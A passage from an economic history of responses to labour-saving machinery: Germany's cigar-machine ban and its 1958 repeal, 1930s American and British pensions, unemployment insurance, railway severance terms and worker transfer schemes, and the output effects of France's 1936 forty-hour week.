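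Der Führer's own report shows that the protected jobs paid poorly. Baden made half of Germany's cigars and had about 42,000 cigar workers, nine-tenths of them women. A full-time worker typically earned 8 to 12 marks a week, compared with about 22 for the average German worker, and older women often earned less than 8. Parents who both rolled cigars brought home about 18 marks between them. Some full-time workers had needed help from the regime's winter charity, and doctors reported that many were undernourished.

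The newspaper blamed competition between firms for the fall in pay. Some manufacturers tried to win customers with better-finished cigars, which took longer to roll, but paid the same rate per cigar, so a worker who rolled half as many in a day earned half as much. Friedrich Bender, the tobacco workers' district leader, said that earnings had generally fallen by 50 per cent. Other firms paid less than the agreed rates. Bender was a Nazi official with reason to blame the previous government, but he was describing conditions nine months after the ban began. Machines had not caused the fall in pay, and the ban did not reverse it.

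Low pay also meant that the ban cost smokers little. Suppose a woman rolls 300 cigars a day, six days a week, for 10 marks a week. Her wages come to about 0.56 pfennigs a cigar. A machine that saved three-quarters of that labour would save about 0.4 pfennigs, or 4 per cent of the price of a ten-pfennig cigar, before the cost of the machine. While wages stayed this low, handwork could compete with machines on price. If wages had risen to the German average, manufacturers would have had much more to gain from mechanising.

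The law could not maintain demand for cigars. Baden had 42,000 cigar workers in 1934. Twenty years later, the new and larger state of Baden-Württemberg had 31,986 people in the entire tobacco trade, and by September 1958 it had 27,264. Over that period, the industry went through war, postwar shortages and a growing preference for cigarettes. Machines were a less likely cause of the decline, because the restriction on them remained in force throughout.

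### Closures under the ban, 1949 to 1958

West Germany kept the law, but small cigar makers continued to close. *Das Tabakgewerbe einschl. des Tabakhandels im II. Rechnungshalbjahr 1953* (1955), by the federal statistics office (Statistisches Bundesamt), records that the number of tobacco plants fell by almost a third, from 2,912 in 1949 to 1,969 in the winter of 1953–54. Most of the plants that closed were small and medium-sized cigar makers, especially those with 1 to 20 factory workers. Family workshops with no employees survived better because they had few costs and regular customers.

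The statisticians gave several reasons. Cigar output was falling slightly, customers increasingly chose branded cigars from large firms, German tobacco leaf had become much more expensive, and machine methods were spreading. The restriction had evidently not kept machines out of cigar factories altogether, nor had it protected small firms from rivals that could afford advertising. A new tobacco tax law in 1953 gave these firms further help, yet 494 registered tobacco plants did no work at all that winter. People in the trade were already discussing grants for owners who agreed to stop production, initially for ten years.

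Many owners then accepted such an offer. The museum guide reports that the cigar producers' association in Upper Baden had 77 manufacturing members in 1955, and that 58 of them took government help to close over the next two years. The national figures, which Statistisches Bundesamt's *Das Tabakgewerbe einschließlich des Tabakhandels im 2. Rechnungshalbjahr 1958* (1960) continues to 1959, show the same wave of closures:

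| Date | Working tobacco plants | Jobs in tobacco manufacturing | Of which home workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1956 | 1,229 | 81,719 | 12,952 |
| March 1957 | 651 | 78,725 | 12,721 |
| March 1958 | 647 | 81,642 | 14,639 |
| September 1958 | 634 | 80,419 | 14,457 |
| March 1959 | 633 | 75,107 | 12,208 |

In the winter of 1956–57, nearly half of the country's working tobacco plants disappeared, but employment fell by less than 4 per cent, or about five jobs for each plant lost. A year later employment was back to its earlier level. The number of plants therefore reflects the fate of small owners far more than the number of people at work.

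### What happened after repeal

The law was a response to unemployment, which was already low in Germany by 1938 and was below 4 per cent in West Germany in 1958. According to the museum guide, German cigar makers had fallen behind their European competitors by the late 1950s. On 29 October 1958 the federal parliament took up a government bill to repeal the law. Nobody asked to speak, and Deutscher Bundestag's *47. Sitzung* (1958) records one vote against. The repeal became law on 9 December.

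Employment in tobacco manufacturing fell by 5,312, or 6.6 per cent, between September 1958 and March 1959, a much larger drop than in either of the two previous winters. Home workers, nearly all of whom made cigars, lost 2,249 jobs, or 15.6 per cent. Most of them lived in North Rhine-Westphalia, where home rolling was customary. There are good reasons not to treat these figures as the number of jobs the ban had been protecting.

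The totals cover cigarettes and pipe tobacco as well as cigars. Plants that made only cigars lost 3,480 jobs that winter and had 44,570 left. The number of cigars sold was 8.2 per cent lower than in the previous winter. Over the full year to March 1959, the cigar-only plants lost 4,585 of their 49,155 jobs, or 9.3 per cent. If their employment had fallen in line with sales, they would have lost about 4,000, so machines and all other causes would account for roughly 550. The calculation is rough, because the sales figure includes plants that also made other tobacco products, but it suggests that most of the first year's loss would have happened even with the ban in place.

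Some of the losses also began before the repeal. Statistisches Bundesamt's *Das Tabakgewerbe einschließlich des Tabakhandels im 1. Rechnungshalbjahr 1958* (1959) reports that cigar-only plants shed 1,105 jobs in the six months to September 1958, and attributes the losses to both weaker sales and rationalisation. Firms may have been preparing for the repeal, which the government had already proposed. The fall in home working only returned it to about its 1954 level of 12,042 people.

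Four months was too short for the March 1959 figures to show the full effect of mechanisation. According to the museum guide, the surviving firms lacked both equipment and skilled workers. They had to start with second-hand machines from other European countries and took several years to catch up.

### The American cigar trade

No law restricted cigar machines in the United States. A machine that spread there in the 1920s let four operators, usually young women, make about 4,000 cigars a day, several times as many per person as hand rollers made. The machines allowed companies to sell a decent cigar for five cents, but Americans were turning to cigarettes. They smoked about 8 billion cigars in 1920 and fewer than 5 billion in 1933.

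The loss of 56,000 cigar-making jobs between 1921 and 1935 therefore had at least two causes, as in Germany. Even without machines, the trade would have needed far fewer rollers. But machines changed who got the remaining work. In a 1932 study of the cigar and cigarette industries, the Women's Bureau found that factories with machines preferred young women and were often in different towns from the closing hand factories. A woman who had rolled cigars for twenty years would have struggled to get one of the new jobs. Many displaced workers who found other jobs earned less than before.

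The National Research Project, the New Deal inquiry into technology and jobs, followed up a group of hand cigar makers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Daniel Creamer and Gladys Swackhamer published the results in 1937 as *Cigar Makers: After the Lay-Off*. Many of these workers were middle-aged or older, no other local employer wanted their skill, and long unemployment was common among them. The city's Amoskeag textile mills had also closed, making it one of the worst places in New England to look for work. As with the telephone operators, the effect of the machine was hard to separate from that of the local slump, and the oldest workers suffered most.

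A German hand roller of the same age was probably less likely to lose her job to a machine in the 1930s, which was a real benefit in a Baden village with one industry. But the job paid about half the average wage, and the ban did not protect it if her employer failed, as hundreds did. The ban also lasted for two decades after the slump, including years when employers elsewhere in Germany were short of workers and might have paid her more.

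The restrictions helped manufacturers mostly by delaying change. Small firms that could not afford machines did not have to compete with larger ones that could, so they had less reason to invest or to leave the trade. Firms that might have modernised during the 1930s, when other Europeans did, had to buy their neighbours' old equipment a generation later. When the state finally paid to shrink the industry, the grants went to owners who closed their plants.

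## Pensions, unemployment insurance and severance pay for displaced workers

Between the wars, some governments and a few employers let firms install any machine they liked and gave money to displaced workers, whereas West Germany later gave grants to cigar manufacturers. Lubin's survey had suggested that many dismissed workers would need the money, even in a boom.

### The "industrial scrap heap"

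American campaigners for old-age pensions were blaming machines for the hardships of older workers well before the Depression. Ciafone's *The Industrial Scrap Heap* follows their argument from union meetings and reform societies to the Social Security Act of 1935. In 1913 Isaac Rubinow, a doctor and economist who became a leading American theorist of social insurance, described old age as an economic disability. A worker might still be fit, he wrote, but too slow for the pace the employer now required. Abraham Epstein, who drafted a pension bill for Pennsylvania, argued in 1922 that machine industry had less use for experience and more for speed.

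Typesetting machines had earlier eliminated three or four of every five jobs in setting type by hand. Newspapers and magazines were growing so fast that the trade recovered and most printers found other work in it. As with the telephone operators, though, many of the oldest workers did not recover. Older men often moved to less skilled jobs or took a union pension.

Older workers suffered most when they had to look for a new job. A New York State commission found that 89 per cent of manufacturers discriminated against applicants past middle age, and that 59 per cent refused even to take applications from older workers. According to the American Federation of Labor, the usual age limit for hiring was 40 for unskilled workers and 45 for skilled ones. Besides machines, some of the benefits meant to protect workers also made firms reluctant to hire older people, because group insurance and accident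 compensation cost employers more for them.

The campaigners also argued that retirement would free jobs for younger people. This is work-sharing over a lifetime instead of a week, and someone still has to pay for it. If one worker in twenty retires on half pay and the employer hires a replacement, the twenty people now at work have to give up 2.5 per cent of their wages to fund the pension. Retirement could also free only a limited number of jobs. The 1930 census counted about 2.2 million workers aged 65 or over. If all of them had retired in 1933 and been replaced, unemployment would have fallen from 12.8 million to about 10.6 million.

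The most popular version came from Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California. In 1933 he proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every American over 60 who stopped working and spent all the money within the month. His movement's literature divided life into youth, work with modern machines from 20 to 60, and leisure. About ten million Americans were over 60, so the full plan would have cost around $25 billion a year, or about half the national income. Townsend clubs nevertheless claimed millions of supporters.

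### How far machines explain the 1935 act

The Social Security Act, which Roosevelt signed on 14 August 1935, was much more modest. Workers and employers each paid 1 per cent of wages from 1937, and workers could draw a monthly pension from the age of 65. A separate part of the act helped the states pay pensions to old people in need, as about thirty already did.

The historians William Graebner and Benjamin Hunnicutt argue that the people who designed the act were mainly worried about unemployment. They quote an influential member of the committee that drew it up, who called it a "plan to take men out of the labor market when they were superannuated", meaning too old to be useful. The rules partly support this view, because pensioners lost their pension for any month in which they held a regular job. Hunnicutt adds that Roosevelt used pensions to placate the unions and weaken the campaign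 for a thirty-hour week. The Senate rejected the thirty-hour amendment two days before Roosevelt signed the pension law, though support for the amendment had been falling for some time.

Other historians doubt that industry had thrown older workers out in large numbers. In the 1930 census, 70 per cent of men aged 65 to 69 still reported an occupation, though this may overstate how many were working, because a man could report his usual occupation while he was out of work. Much of the earlier fall in work at older ages came from the decline of farming, where people had kept working late in life. Many retired people also had savings, property or help from their children. Ciafone accepts that talk of older workers being thrown on the scrap heap did not fit most older people's experience, but argues that it still won support for pensions.

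The act's timetable weakens Graebner and Hunnicutt's argument. Monthly pensions were not due to start until 1942, although Congress later moved the date up to 1940. A government that mainly wanted to free up jobs for the unemployed of 1935 would probably not have made them wait seven years, or started by deducting contributions from wages. The Depression, which had wiped out savings and overwhelmed local relief, and pressure from Townsend's clubs better explain why Congress acted when it did. The fear of machines helps to explain why so many unions, reformers and even employers already agreed with the idea.

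### Unemployment insurance in Britain

Unemployment insurance pays people a weekly benefit when they are out of work, funded by small regular payments made while they are employed. Britain made it compulsory in 1911 for about 2.25 million workers in trades where work was irregular, such as building and shipbuilding. The worker and the employer each paid 2½ pence a week, and the state added a third of their combined payment. A worker who lost his job could draw 7 shillings a week for up to 15 weeks in a year. In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to over 11 million people, but left out farm workers and domestic servants in private homes.

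The scheme worked as insurance only while unemployment was low and brief. In the 1920s hundreds of thousands of miners, shipbuilders and textile workers used up the benefits they had paid for, and governments kept extending their payments instead of leaving the workers to rely on the poor law. By the end of 1931 the fund owed the Treasury more than £100 million. The government cut benefits by a tenth, limited insurance benefit to 26 weeks, and tested the whole household's income when people needed help for longer. New rules also took benefit away from many married women.

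Such funds have to limit benefits because their contributions can cover only a minority of workers each year. Suppose employers pay 2.7 per cent of wages into a fund that pays half wages for up to 16 weeks. Each job brings in 0.027 × 52, or about 1.4 weeks' wages a year, and a worker who draws the full benefit receives 8 weeks' wages. The fund can afford to pay the full benefit to about one worker in six each year. When a quarter of the labour force is out of work, often for more than a year, the fund needs borrowed money or taxes.

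### Wisconsin and the 1935 act

Wisconsin passed the first American unemployment insurance law in January 1932. Only employers contributed, each to an account for its own workers. An employer paid 2 per cent of wages until its account held $55 per employee, then 1 per cent until it held $75, and then nothing. A dismissed worker received half pay, up to $10 a week, for at most ten weeks a year.

The law was intended to discourage layoffs, and its separate accounts rewarded employers who avoided them. A firm with 100 workers on $1,200 a year would fill its account in about four years and then stop paying. If it replaced 30 of them with a machine, up to $3,000 would leave the account. This was a small charge on displacement, at most $100 per worker, when a worker on $24 a week earned $1,248 a year. But benefits depended on the former employer's account, so a failing firm could run out of money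 to pay the workers it dismissed.

Other states hesitated to follow, because their employers would have paid a tax that competitors elsewhere did not. The Social Security Act removed this obstacle by taxing the payrolls of firms with eight or more employees in every state, at a rate that reached 3 per cent in 1938. Employers could offset up to 90 per cent of the tax with contributions to an approved state scheme. On a payroll of $100,000, a firm in a state with a scheme paid $2,700 to the state and $300 to the federal government. In a state without one, it paid the whole $3,000 to the federal government and its workers got no unemployment benefits. By the summer of 1937 every state had a scheme, typically paying half wages, up to $15 a week, for up to about 16 weeks.

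Sixteen weeks of benefit was too short for many displaced workers. The Women's Bureau questioned dismissed telephone operators, who had no such benefit, and found that more than a third still had no work after a year.

But the operators would not have had to prove that they had lost their jobs to a dial exchange. An official checked that claimants had worked long enough in an insured job, were able and available to work, and had not quit, gone on strike or been fired for misconduct. It did not matter why the employer had too many staff, so officials never had to decide which workers a machine had displaced, something Kaplan had been unable to do.

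The same feature made the schemes useful against the slump itself. The Washington State Legislature's *Title 50 RCW*, the state's unemployment insurance code, declares that saving funds in periods of employment and paying them out in periods of unemployment will maintain purchasing power. On this reasoning, benefits support demand when it is weakest. The American schemes came too late to do much of this in the 1930s, since most states paid no benefits until 1938.

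Vickers and Ziebarth call support of this kind passive because governments set it up before the change that it later cushions. Their example is disability insurance, which Congress added to Social Security in 1956 for people too ill to work. They describe its growth as one of the most important American responses to the long decline of factory jobs, although nobody had designed it for that. A programme can cushion a change it was not designed for only if eligibility does not depend on what caused a person's need, and disability insurance reached only those who could show a lasting disability.

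### The railway agreement of May 1936

Severance pay, by contrast, normally depends on the reason for the dismissal. American railways had paid it occasionally. *The Small Book of Railroad Employee Protections* (Griffin, 2017), a history by a lawyer for the railway unions, reports that when two lines merged in 1930, for example, clerks who could not get another post or a pension received two months' pay. The unions' lawyer at the time told Congress that 800,000 of the 1.8 million workers they represented were unemployed by 1933.

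In 1933 Congress wanted railways to save money by combining stations and workshops, but barred them from using the programme to cut staff below the May 1933 level. Since the savings came mostly from employing fewer people, almost none were combined. With the ban about to expire, the unions backed a bill in Congress that would have required generous dismissal pay. Roosevelt urged the unions and railways to settle the matter themselves, and on 21 May 1936 they signed the Washington Job Protection Agreement. Time's *Dismissal Pay* reported that it covered 85 per cent of the railway operators and 20 of the 21 main unions.

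A railway worker who lost his job because two or more railways had combined their facilities could choose between a monthly allowance of 60 per cent of his average pay over the previous twelve months and resigning for a lump sum. Both depended on length of service. TCU's *September 25, 1964 Agreement* (2006), a railway union's edition of a later contract, quotes the main clauses of the earlier agreement.

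A clerk who earned $6 a day and worked 25 days a month made $150, and his monthly allowance would be $90. For the lump sum, the agreement defined a month's pay as 30 times the daily rate, or $180 for this clerk.

| Years of service | Months of allowance | Total allowance | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 6 | $540 | $540 |
| 2 to 3 | 12 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| 3 to 5 | 18 | $1,620 | $1,620 |
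| 5 to 10 | 36 | $3,240 | $2,160 |
| 10 to 15 | 48 | $4,320 | $2,160 |
| 15 or more | 60 | $5,400 | $2,160 |

For someone with less than five years' service, the two choices came to the same amount. With twelve years, the clerk would do better with the allowance if he expected to draw it for more than two years. The railway could stop the allowance if he refused to return to a comparable job that did not require him to move house. If he found work on another railway at $100 a month, his allowance would fall from $90 to $50 to keep his total income from exceeding his old pay. But if he took a $100 job in a shop, he would keep the full $90 and have more than his old pay. Unemployment insurance stops or shrinks when a person finds work, whereas this allowance gave a railwayman an incentive to leave the industry.

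The agreement also protected workers who were not dismissed in the merger. A worker who had to take a lower-paid post received the difference in pay for up to five years. One who had to move was entitled to moving costs and to compensation if he sold his house at a loss. Under seniority rules, a man whose job disappeared could take the post of someone with shorter service, who might then displace someone more junior still. The agreement paid whichever worker was left without a job as a result.

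Time described the agreement as compensation for workers hurt by technological improvements, but Griffin points out that it applied only to joint action by two or more railways. A railway that closed its own workshop or bought a machine that did the work of ten men owed the displaced workers nothing under the agreement. It also did not cover men who lost their jobs because traffic had fallen, as most of the 800,000 had. Time reported that 150,000 people might lose their jobs if the railways carried out every merger the federal coordinator had proposed, but few of those mergers took place.

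### How the railway terms spread

In 1938 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, imposed the same level of protection when one part of the Rock Island system leased another. The lease would save at least $500,000 over five years, and the Commission estimated that protecting the workers would cost $290,000. So the workers received up to 58 per cent of the savings for a limited period, and the company kept all the savings after that. The trustees objected that the workers' losses were a private matter. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1939, partly because it thought treating workers unfairly would make mergers harder.

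In 1940, Congress made protection compulsory for approved mergers, but only for four years from the date of the order. Several railways were building a joint terminal in New Orleans under an order whose protection would end in May 1952, although they had until the end of 1954 to finish. Many of the workers would have lost their jobs after their right to compensation had expired. In *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. United States* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could require protection for longer.

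When Congress began giving grants to public transport in 1964, it made them conditional on workers on city buses and underground railways having at least the protection that railway workers had in mergers, as well as paid training or retraining (law reprinted in American Transit Association, *Agreement Provisions Pertaining to the Labor Standard Requirements*, 1968). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Model Agreement* for transit protects workers for as long as they had been employed before the change, up to six years. When Amtrak took over passenger trains in 1971, workers who lost their jobs became entitled to their full former pay for up to six years. The regulator extended similar terms to freight mergers in 1979.

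The railway terms did not cover new machines until the 1964 contract, which TCU reproduces. The contract applied to the mechanics who repaired locomotives and carriages, listed "technological changes" among the reasons for compensation, and put the burden of proof on the railway. By then, diesel locomotives, which need far less repair than steam engines, had already eliminated many of their jobs. According to Griffin, the number of these workers fell from over 256,000 in 1955 to about 149,000 in 1962.

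Griffin also argues that the protections later hurt the unions. From the 1980s, railways persuaded arbitrators and regulators to let them override union contracts that stood in the way of a merger, by arguing that workers were receiving compensation. Griffin was the unions' lawyer and not neutral, but he documents several cases.

### The musicians had less to sell

The American Federation of Musicians tried to keep its members working in cinemas instead of seeking severance pay for them. In some cities, local unions struck or threatened to strike to win contracts that made owners keep a minimum number of players, but these contracts lasted only a season or two. In 1930 the union then ran advertisements featuring robots, which asked readers to demand live players. The campaign cost about $50 for each musician who had lost a job by then, little more than a week's pay at a small theatre.

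Cinema audiences liked the talkies, so few people stayed away. A cinema with sound equipment could open every night without musicians, so a strike by them did it no harm. The railways, by contrast, needed a deal with their unions, because a federal law kept them from the savings of mergers until 1936 and the unions' bill to replace it could have cost them more.

The musicians did better once they withheld work that employers still needed. Record companies could not make new records without players, and in August 1942 the union's members stopped recording. Within about two years the main companies had agreed to pay the union a small royalty on each record, which went into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. The fund helped the trade as a whole, but a cinema pianist who had lost his job in 1930 had by then waited more than a decade.

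### Moving and retraining workers in Britain

Britain paid unemployment benefit and also tried to move people to where the jobs were. In 1928 the Industrial Transference Board, a government committee, reported that about 200,000 miners would never find work in coal again. Machines were part of the reason, cutting about 8 per cent of British coal in 1913 and nearly 60 per cent in 1938. But coal exports roughly halved over the same period, and shipyards and cotton mills also lost foreign customers, so most people in the transfer scheme were out of work because of declining trade.

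The Ministry of Labour paid workers' fares and lodgings, lent them money, and later helped with the cost of moving their families. It moved roughly 200,000 people over the ten years from 1928, more than 40,000 of them in 1929. Numbers then fell sharply, because the slump had reached the towns where they were supposed to find work. Probably at least a quarter of those who moved went home again. Some were lonely or could not afford the rents, and some lost their new jobs.

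Government training centres taught trades such as building and engineering, and most of the men who finished a course in the later 1930s found work. The instructional centres, by contrast, were mostly camps where long-term unemployed men spent about three months felling trees and making roads to get them used to hard work again. Close to 200,000 men had passed through them by 1939, and only a small minority got a job as a result. Courses for women mostly prepared them for domestic service, which the unemployment insurance scheme did not cover.

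The trade courses may have had better results partly because officials picked men they thought they could place. The success of training also depended on employers hiring, which they did once rearmament began but had not done in 1932.

### Coverage, cost and the people left out

| Measure | Who qualified | Who paid | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US old-age pensions, 1935 | Workers in industry and commerce from the age of 65 | Workers and employers equally | Still running, and much larger |
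| US unemployment insurance, 1935 | Staff of firms with eight or more employees | Employers | Still running in every state |
| Railway job protection, 1936 | Railway workers who lost jobs or pay through mergers | The merging railways | Extended by law to transit and passenger rail |
| British transfer and training, 1928 | Unemployed people in depressed areas, at officials' discretion | Taxpayers | Largely ended with the war |

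The schemes that paid the most covered the fewest people. A clerk on $150 a month with twelve years' service could receive $4,320 from a railway, but at most $240 under a typical state insurance law. A merging railway could pay more because it had a known saving to share with a known group of workers, while a state fund had to spread a small tax over everyone who might lose a job. The schemes that covered more people lasted because nearly every workplace had people who had paid in or expected to claim.

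Pensions and unemployment insurance in the United States both excluded farm workers and domestic servants, which shut out roughly two-thirds of Black workers, compared with a little over a quarter of white workers. Ciafone connects this to the scrap-heap argument, in which the person who deserved a pension was usually a white man worn out by factory work. Larry DeWitt, a historian at the Social Security Administration, attributed the exclusions mainly to officials' fear that they could not collect contributions from millions of small farms and households. Britain had excluded the same occupations in 1920 for reasons other than race, which favours DeWitt's explanation.

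Some of the poorest workers displaced by machines were in farming. A cotton planter who replaced sharecroppers with tractors owed them nothing under these laws, and the families had no insured wages to claim on. Congress began adding regular farm and domestic workers to the pension scheme in 1950. Federal law did not extend unemployment insurance to large farms until 1978, several years after machines had taken over nearly all of the American cotton harvest.

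## The French forty-hour week of 1936

American unions had wanted a shorter week with no cut in weekly pay. In June 1936 France made this the law for most of industry and commerce, reducing the legal week from 48 hours to 40.

### The international convention of 1935

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the League of Nations' labour agency, had been discussing shorter hours since 1931. On 22 June 1935 its conference in Geneva adopted a treaty in favour of the forty-hour week, the *Forty-Hour Week Convention, 1935* (1935). The preamble describes the unemployed as in hardship through no fault of their own and states that workers should share in the "rapid technical progress which is a characteristic of modern industry". Countries were also supposed to maintain workers' standard of living when they cut hours.

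An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it. This one needed two ratifications to take effect, and UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Reduction of Hours of Work to Forty a Week*, a treaty record, gives the starting date as June 1957. Australia ratified it in 1970. Governments had reason to hold back, since a country that shortened hours alone could raise its exporters' costs but not its competitors'. France adopted a forty-hour week anyway, a year after the Geneva conference.

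### Forty hours at forty-eight hours' pay

The Depression lasted longer in France than in most countries. Governments kept the franc on the gold standard until September 1936, and output fell by 15 per cent between 1930 and 1936. In May 1936 the Popular Front, an alliance of Radicals, Socialists and Communists, won the parliamentary elections, and workers responded with strikes and factory occupations. In June alone, 1.8 million workers took part in more than 12,000 strikes, according to Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2016), in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression*.

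The new prime minister, the Socialist Léon Blum, brought employers and unions together in early June, and they agreed to raise private-sector wages by 7 to 15 per cent. Within two weeks parliament had also voted for collective bargaining rights, two weeks' paid holiday and the forty-hour week. The forty-hour week had hardly featured in the Popular Front's programme. Blum's government adopted it under pressure from the strikers (Brisset and Fèvre, *The Rise of the Conjuncturists*, 2024).

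Blum's ministers expected these measures to increase spending, because workers would have more money and free time. Factories could then run closer to capacity and make each unit more cheaply. Prices would fall, exports would rise, and France would not have to devalue the franc. Employers would also have to hire people to replace the lost hours. Blum wanted higher wages and lower prices, whereas Roosevelt's recovery act had tried to raise both.

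Lower prices were unlikely, given what the measures did to the cost of an hour's work. Take a worker who earned 240 francs for 48 hours, or 5 francs an hour:

- The same 240 francs for 40 hours comes to 6 francs an hour, a rise of 20 per cent.
- With the June wage rises, weekly pay goes up to between 257 and 276 francs, or 6.42 to 6.90 francs an hour. That is 28 to 38 per cent more than before.
- With two weeks' paid holiday, the employer pays for 52 weeks and gets 50 weeks' work. This brings the total rise to about 34 to 44 per cent.

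Philippe Schwob, an economist at a Paris research institute, estimated that hourly pay rose even more, by 60 per cent between June 1936 and January 1937, and that production costs rose by 40 per cent. Many of the new labour contracts linked wages to prices, so pay rose again whenever the cost of living did.

Charles Spinasse, the minister for the national economy, understood that only a matching rise in output per hour could absorb such a rise in hourly pay. In March 1937 he warned that higher production costs would be "a fatal blow to the government's experiment". He was counting on new equipment and better organisation to keep costs down, and had set up a national centre to help firms reorganise. So the forty-hour week, which was meant to give workers a share of the gains from machines, could only work as planned if employers installed more machines.

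### Recovery and relapse

Production fell in the summer of 1936 and the Bank of France lost gold. On 26 September the government gave in and devalued the franc. Industrial production then rose by 12 per cent in nine months, and recorded unemployment fell from 448,000 in August 1936 to 340,000 in June 1937. By the summer of 1937 the forty-hour week applied to almost every industry. Production then fell back to its level before the devaluation, while prices kept rising.

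In France inflation jumped but industrial production fell, which was unusual. When people expect prices to rise and interest rates don't change, borrowing to buy now becomes cheaper than waiting, so spending tends to increase. Cohen-Setton and colleagues compared 21 countries that left the gold standard in the 1930s and found that those where inflation rose most generally had the strongest industrial growth in the next two years. The Netherlands also devalued in 1936, and its industry grew strongly.

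The timing suggests that the forty-hour week ended the recovery, but the United States also fell into recession in 1937, which could have hurt France too. Cohen-Setton and colleagues therefore looked at individual industries.

### Twenty-two industries, one after another

The law did not apply everywhere at once. The labour ministry had to consult employers and unions in each industry before it issued a decree, so the start dates varied:

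| Forty-hour week began | Industries in the study |
|---|---|
| November 1936 | Coal, potash, iron and steel, zinc, metal working, cars |
| December 1936 | Metal mining, construction |
| January 1937 | Cotton, wool, silk, rayon, linen, hemp |
| March and April 1937 | Chemicals, leather, paper |
| May to August 1937 | Bauxite, oil, salt |

The ministry does not seem to have begun with the industries in most trouble, whose output might have fallen even without a decree. It opened talks for 20 of the 22 industries in June or August 1936, and how long the talks lasted depended partly on technical questions, such as the rules on miners' breaks. An industry's output also did not fall unusually in the months before its decree took effect.

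Cohen-Setton and colleagues compared output growth in industries where the law had just begun to apply with growth in other industries in the same month. They found that the law cut output by about 5 per cent when it took effect. After twelve months, output was 5 to 7 per cent lower in the estimates that removed changes common to all industries, and 15 to 18 per cent lower in those that did not. The larger figure may include the effects of the American recession or anything else that hurt French industry as a whole in 1937.

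The study covers 22 industries, but several of them, including all the textile trades, came under the law together, so they provide less evidence than 22 separate cases would. When Cohen-Setton and colleagues combined such industries into 13 groups, the immediate fall was still 3.5 to 5 per cent, but some of these estimates were only borderline statistically significant. The evidence on prices is weaker still. In 12 industries the law seems to have raised prices immediately by 5 to 6 per cent, but the effect shrinks to about 2 per cent, and could be zero, if the estimate includes changes common to all industries. The price records were also poor. The recorded price of coal, for example, did not change for nearly a year.

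Average weekly hours in large firms fell by about 12 per cent. If output fell by 5 per cent, employers must have made up more than half the lost time by hiring people or getting more done per hour. If output fell by 15 per cent, they made up none of it. The true fall in hours may have been smaller than 12 per cent, because the official form changed when the law took effect and no longer separated people working exactly 40 hours from those working longer.

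### Why firms with customers did not expand

Higher labour costs meant higher prices, which would normally reduce sales. But French firms also had trouble filling the orders they already had.

The 1936 census counted 823,000 unemployed, about 4 per cent of the working population, which implies a total of roughly 20 million. By the work-sharing formula used for Kellogg's, making up for a 12 per cent cut in hours takes nearly 14 per cent more workers, or about 1.4 million people if the law covered half the working population. France did not have that many unemployed, whereas a quarter of the American labour force was out of work at the time of Roosevelt's 1933 agreement. French unemployment statistics were unreliable and probably missed many people who wanted work, but the gap between 823,000 and 1.4 million was large.

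The supply of skilled workers limited output more than the total number of workers did. For example, if an engineering works has 10 toolmakers who set up the machines for 90 operators, cutting the week from 48 hours to 40 reduces the toolmakers' time from 480 hours to 400. If the firm can't find another toolmaker, it can use only five-sixths of its old machine time. The 90 operators, now also on 40 hours, can already cover that time, so output falls by a sixth and the firm has no reason to hire anyone, however many unemployed labourers apply. Aluminium, mining, and mechanical and motor engineering all ran short of skilled workers in this way.

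The decrees allowed exemptions, but employers had to consult workers' organisations before using them, and the organisations often thought the requests misguided. After 1938, an American firm could simply pay time and a half for the extra hours.

A 2015 draft by Cohen-Setton and colleagues sets out a simple model of what went wrong. Firms hire as long as an extra hour of work brings in more than it costs. If the law pushes the cost of that hour above what the extra output sells for, firms stop expanding even with customers waiting, and cheap credit can't help. Many economists now use models in which demand alone determines output in a slump. When Cohen-Setton and colleagues put the forty-hour week into such a model, it predicted that French output would more than double, because people would rush to buy before prices rose. Gauti Eggertsson had used similar reasoning to argue that Roosevelt's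 recovery act helped to end the American slump, but the French case is evidence against that reasoning.

### The case for the law

Blum's defenders put more of the blame on investors and employers. Wealthy people moved money out of the country in 1936 and again in 1937, and Blum resigned in June 1937 when parliament refused him emergency powers to deal with the outflow. Employers had signed the June 1936 agreement while strikers occupied their factories, and many wanted to undo it. In some plants the old discipline never fully returned.

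Cohen-Setton and colleagues answer that business investment grew by 43 per cent between 1935 and 1937, so firms had not stopped investing. They also point out that capital flight pushes a currency down, which normally helps exporters. Their investment figure somewhat overstates the strength of investment, because 1935 was close to the bottom of the slump. They respond to the argument that fear of war held France back by noting that Belgium and the Netherlands grew strongly after devaluing, though both are closer to Germany's industrial heartland. But both countries were neutral and were not rearming on the French scale.

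A war scare or capital flight would have affected most industries in the same month, so neither explains why each industry's output dropped when its own decree took effect. The finding that the law reduced output by about 5 per cent is therefore fairly secure, but the claim that it caused the whole stagnation of 1937 and 1938 is less secure.

The law's supporters also wanted workers to have more free time and a larger share of what industry produced. Cohen-Setton and colleagues note that they estimate the law's effect on output, not on welfare. Many workers might accept 5 per cent less output in return for a sixth less work, but fewer would accept 15 per cent less. It's unclear what else Blum could have offered in June 1936, with nearly two million people on strike and some observers expecting a revolution.

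Workers gained free time but little extra spending power. In May 1937 an hour's pay bought 21 per cent more than it had a year earlier, so someone who had gone from 48 hours to 40 could buy only about 1 per cent more with a week's pay. Blum's plan for recovery had relied on workers buying a good deal more.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki spent several months in Paris in 1936 studying Blum's policy. His 1938 essay on it, "The Lesson of the Blum Experiment", is in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1990). According to Cohen-Setton and colleagues, he argued that real hourly pay rose because rents and food prices rose slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hourly wages and factory prices both rise by 40 per cent, while rent and food, which take half of a worker's budget, rise by 10 per cent. The cost of living goes up by 25 per cent, and an hour's pay buys 12 per cent more. Factory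 owners have then passed on the whole wage increase, and workers have gained at the expense of landlords and farmers, who charge 10 per cent more but pay 40 per cent more for factory goods.

### The economists who campaigned against it

Some of the law's most effective opponents worked for the government that had passed it. Brisset and Fèvre describe how Blum brought in a new type of adviser, the *conjoncturiste*, who used statistics to assess the current state of the economy. Robert Marjolin was 24 when he joined Blum's staff, and had recently praised Roosevelt for cutting hours without cutting wages. Alfred Sauvy, a government statistician, wrote briefing notes for Spinasse's ministry. By 1937 both were campaigning to repeal the forty-hour week, and Marjolin later called it a "law of national treason".

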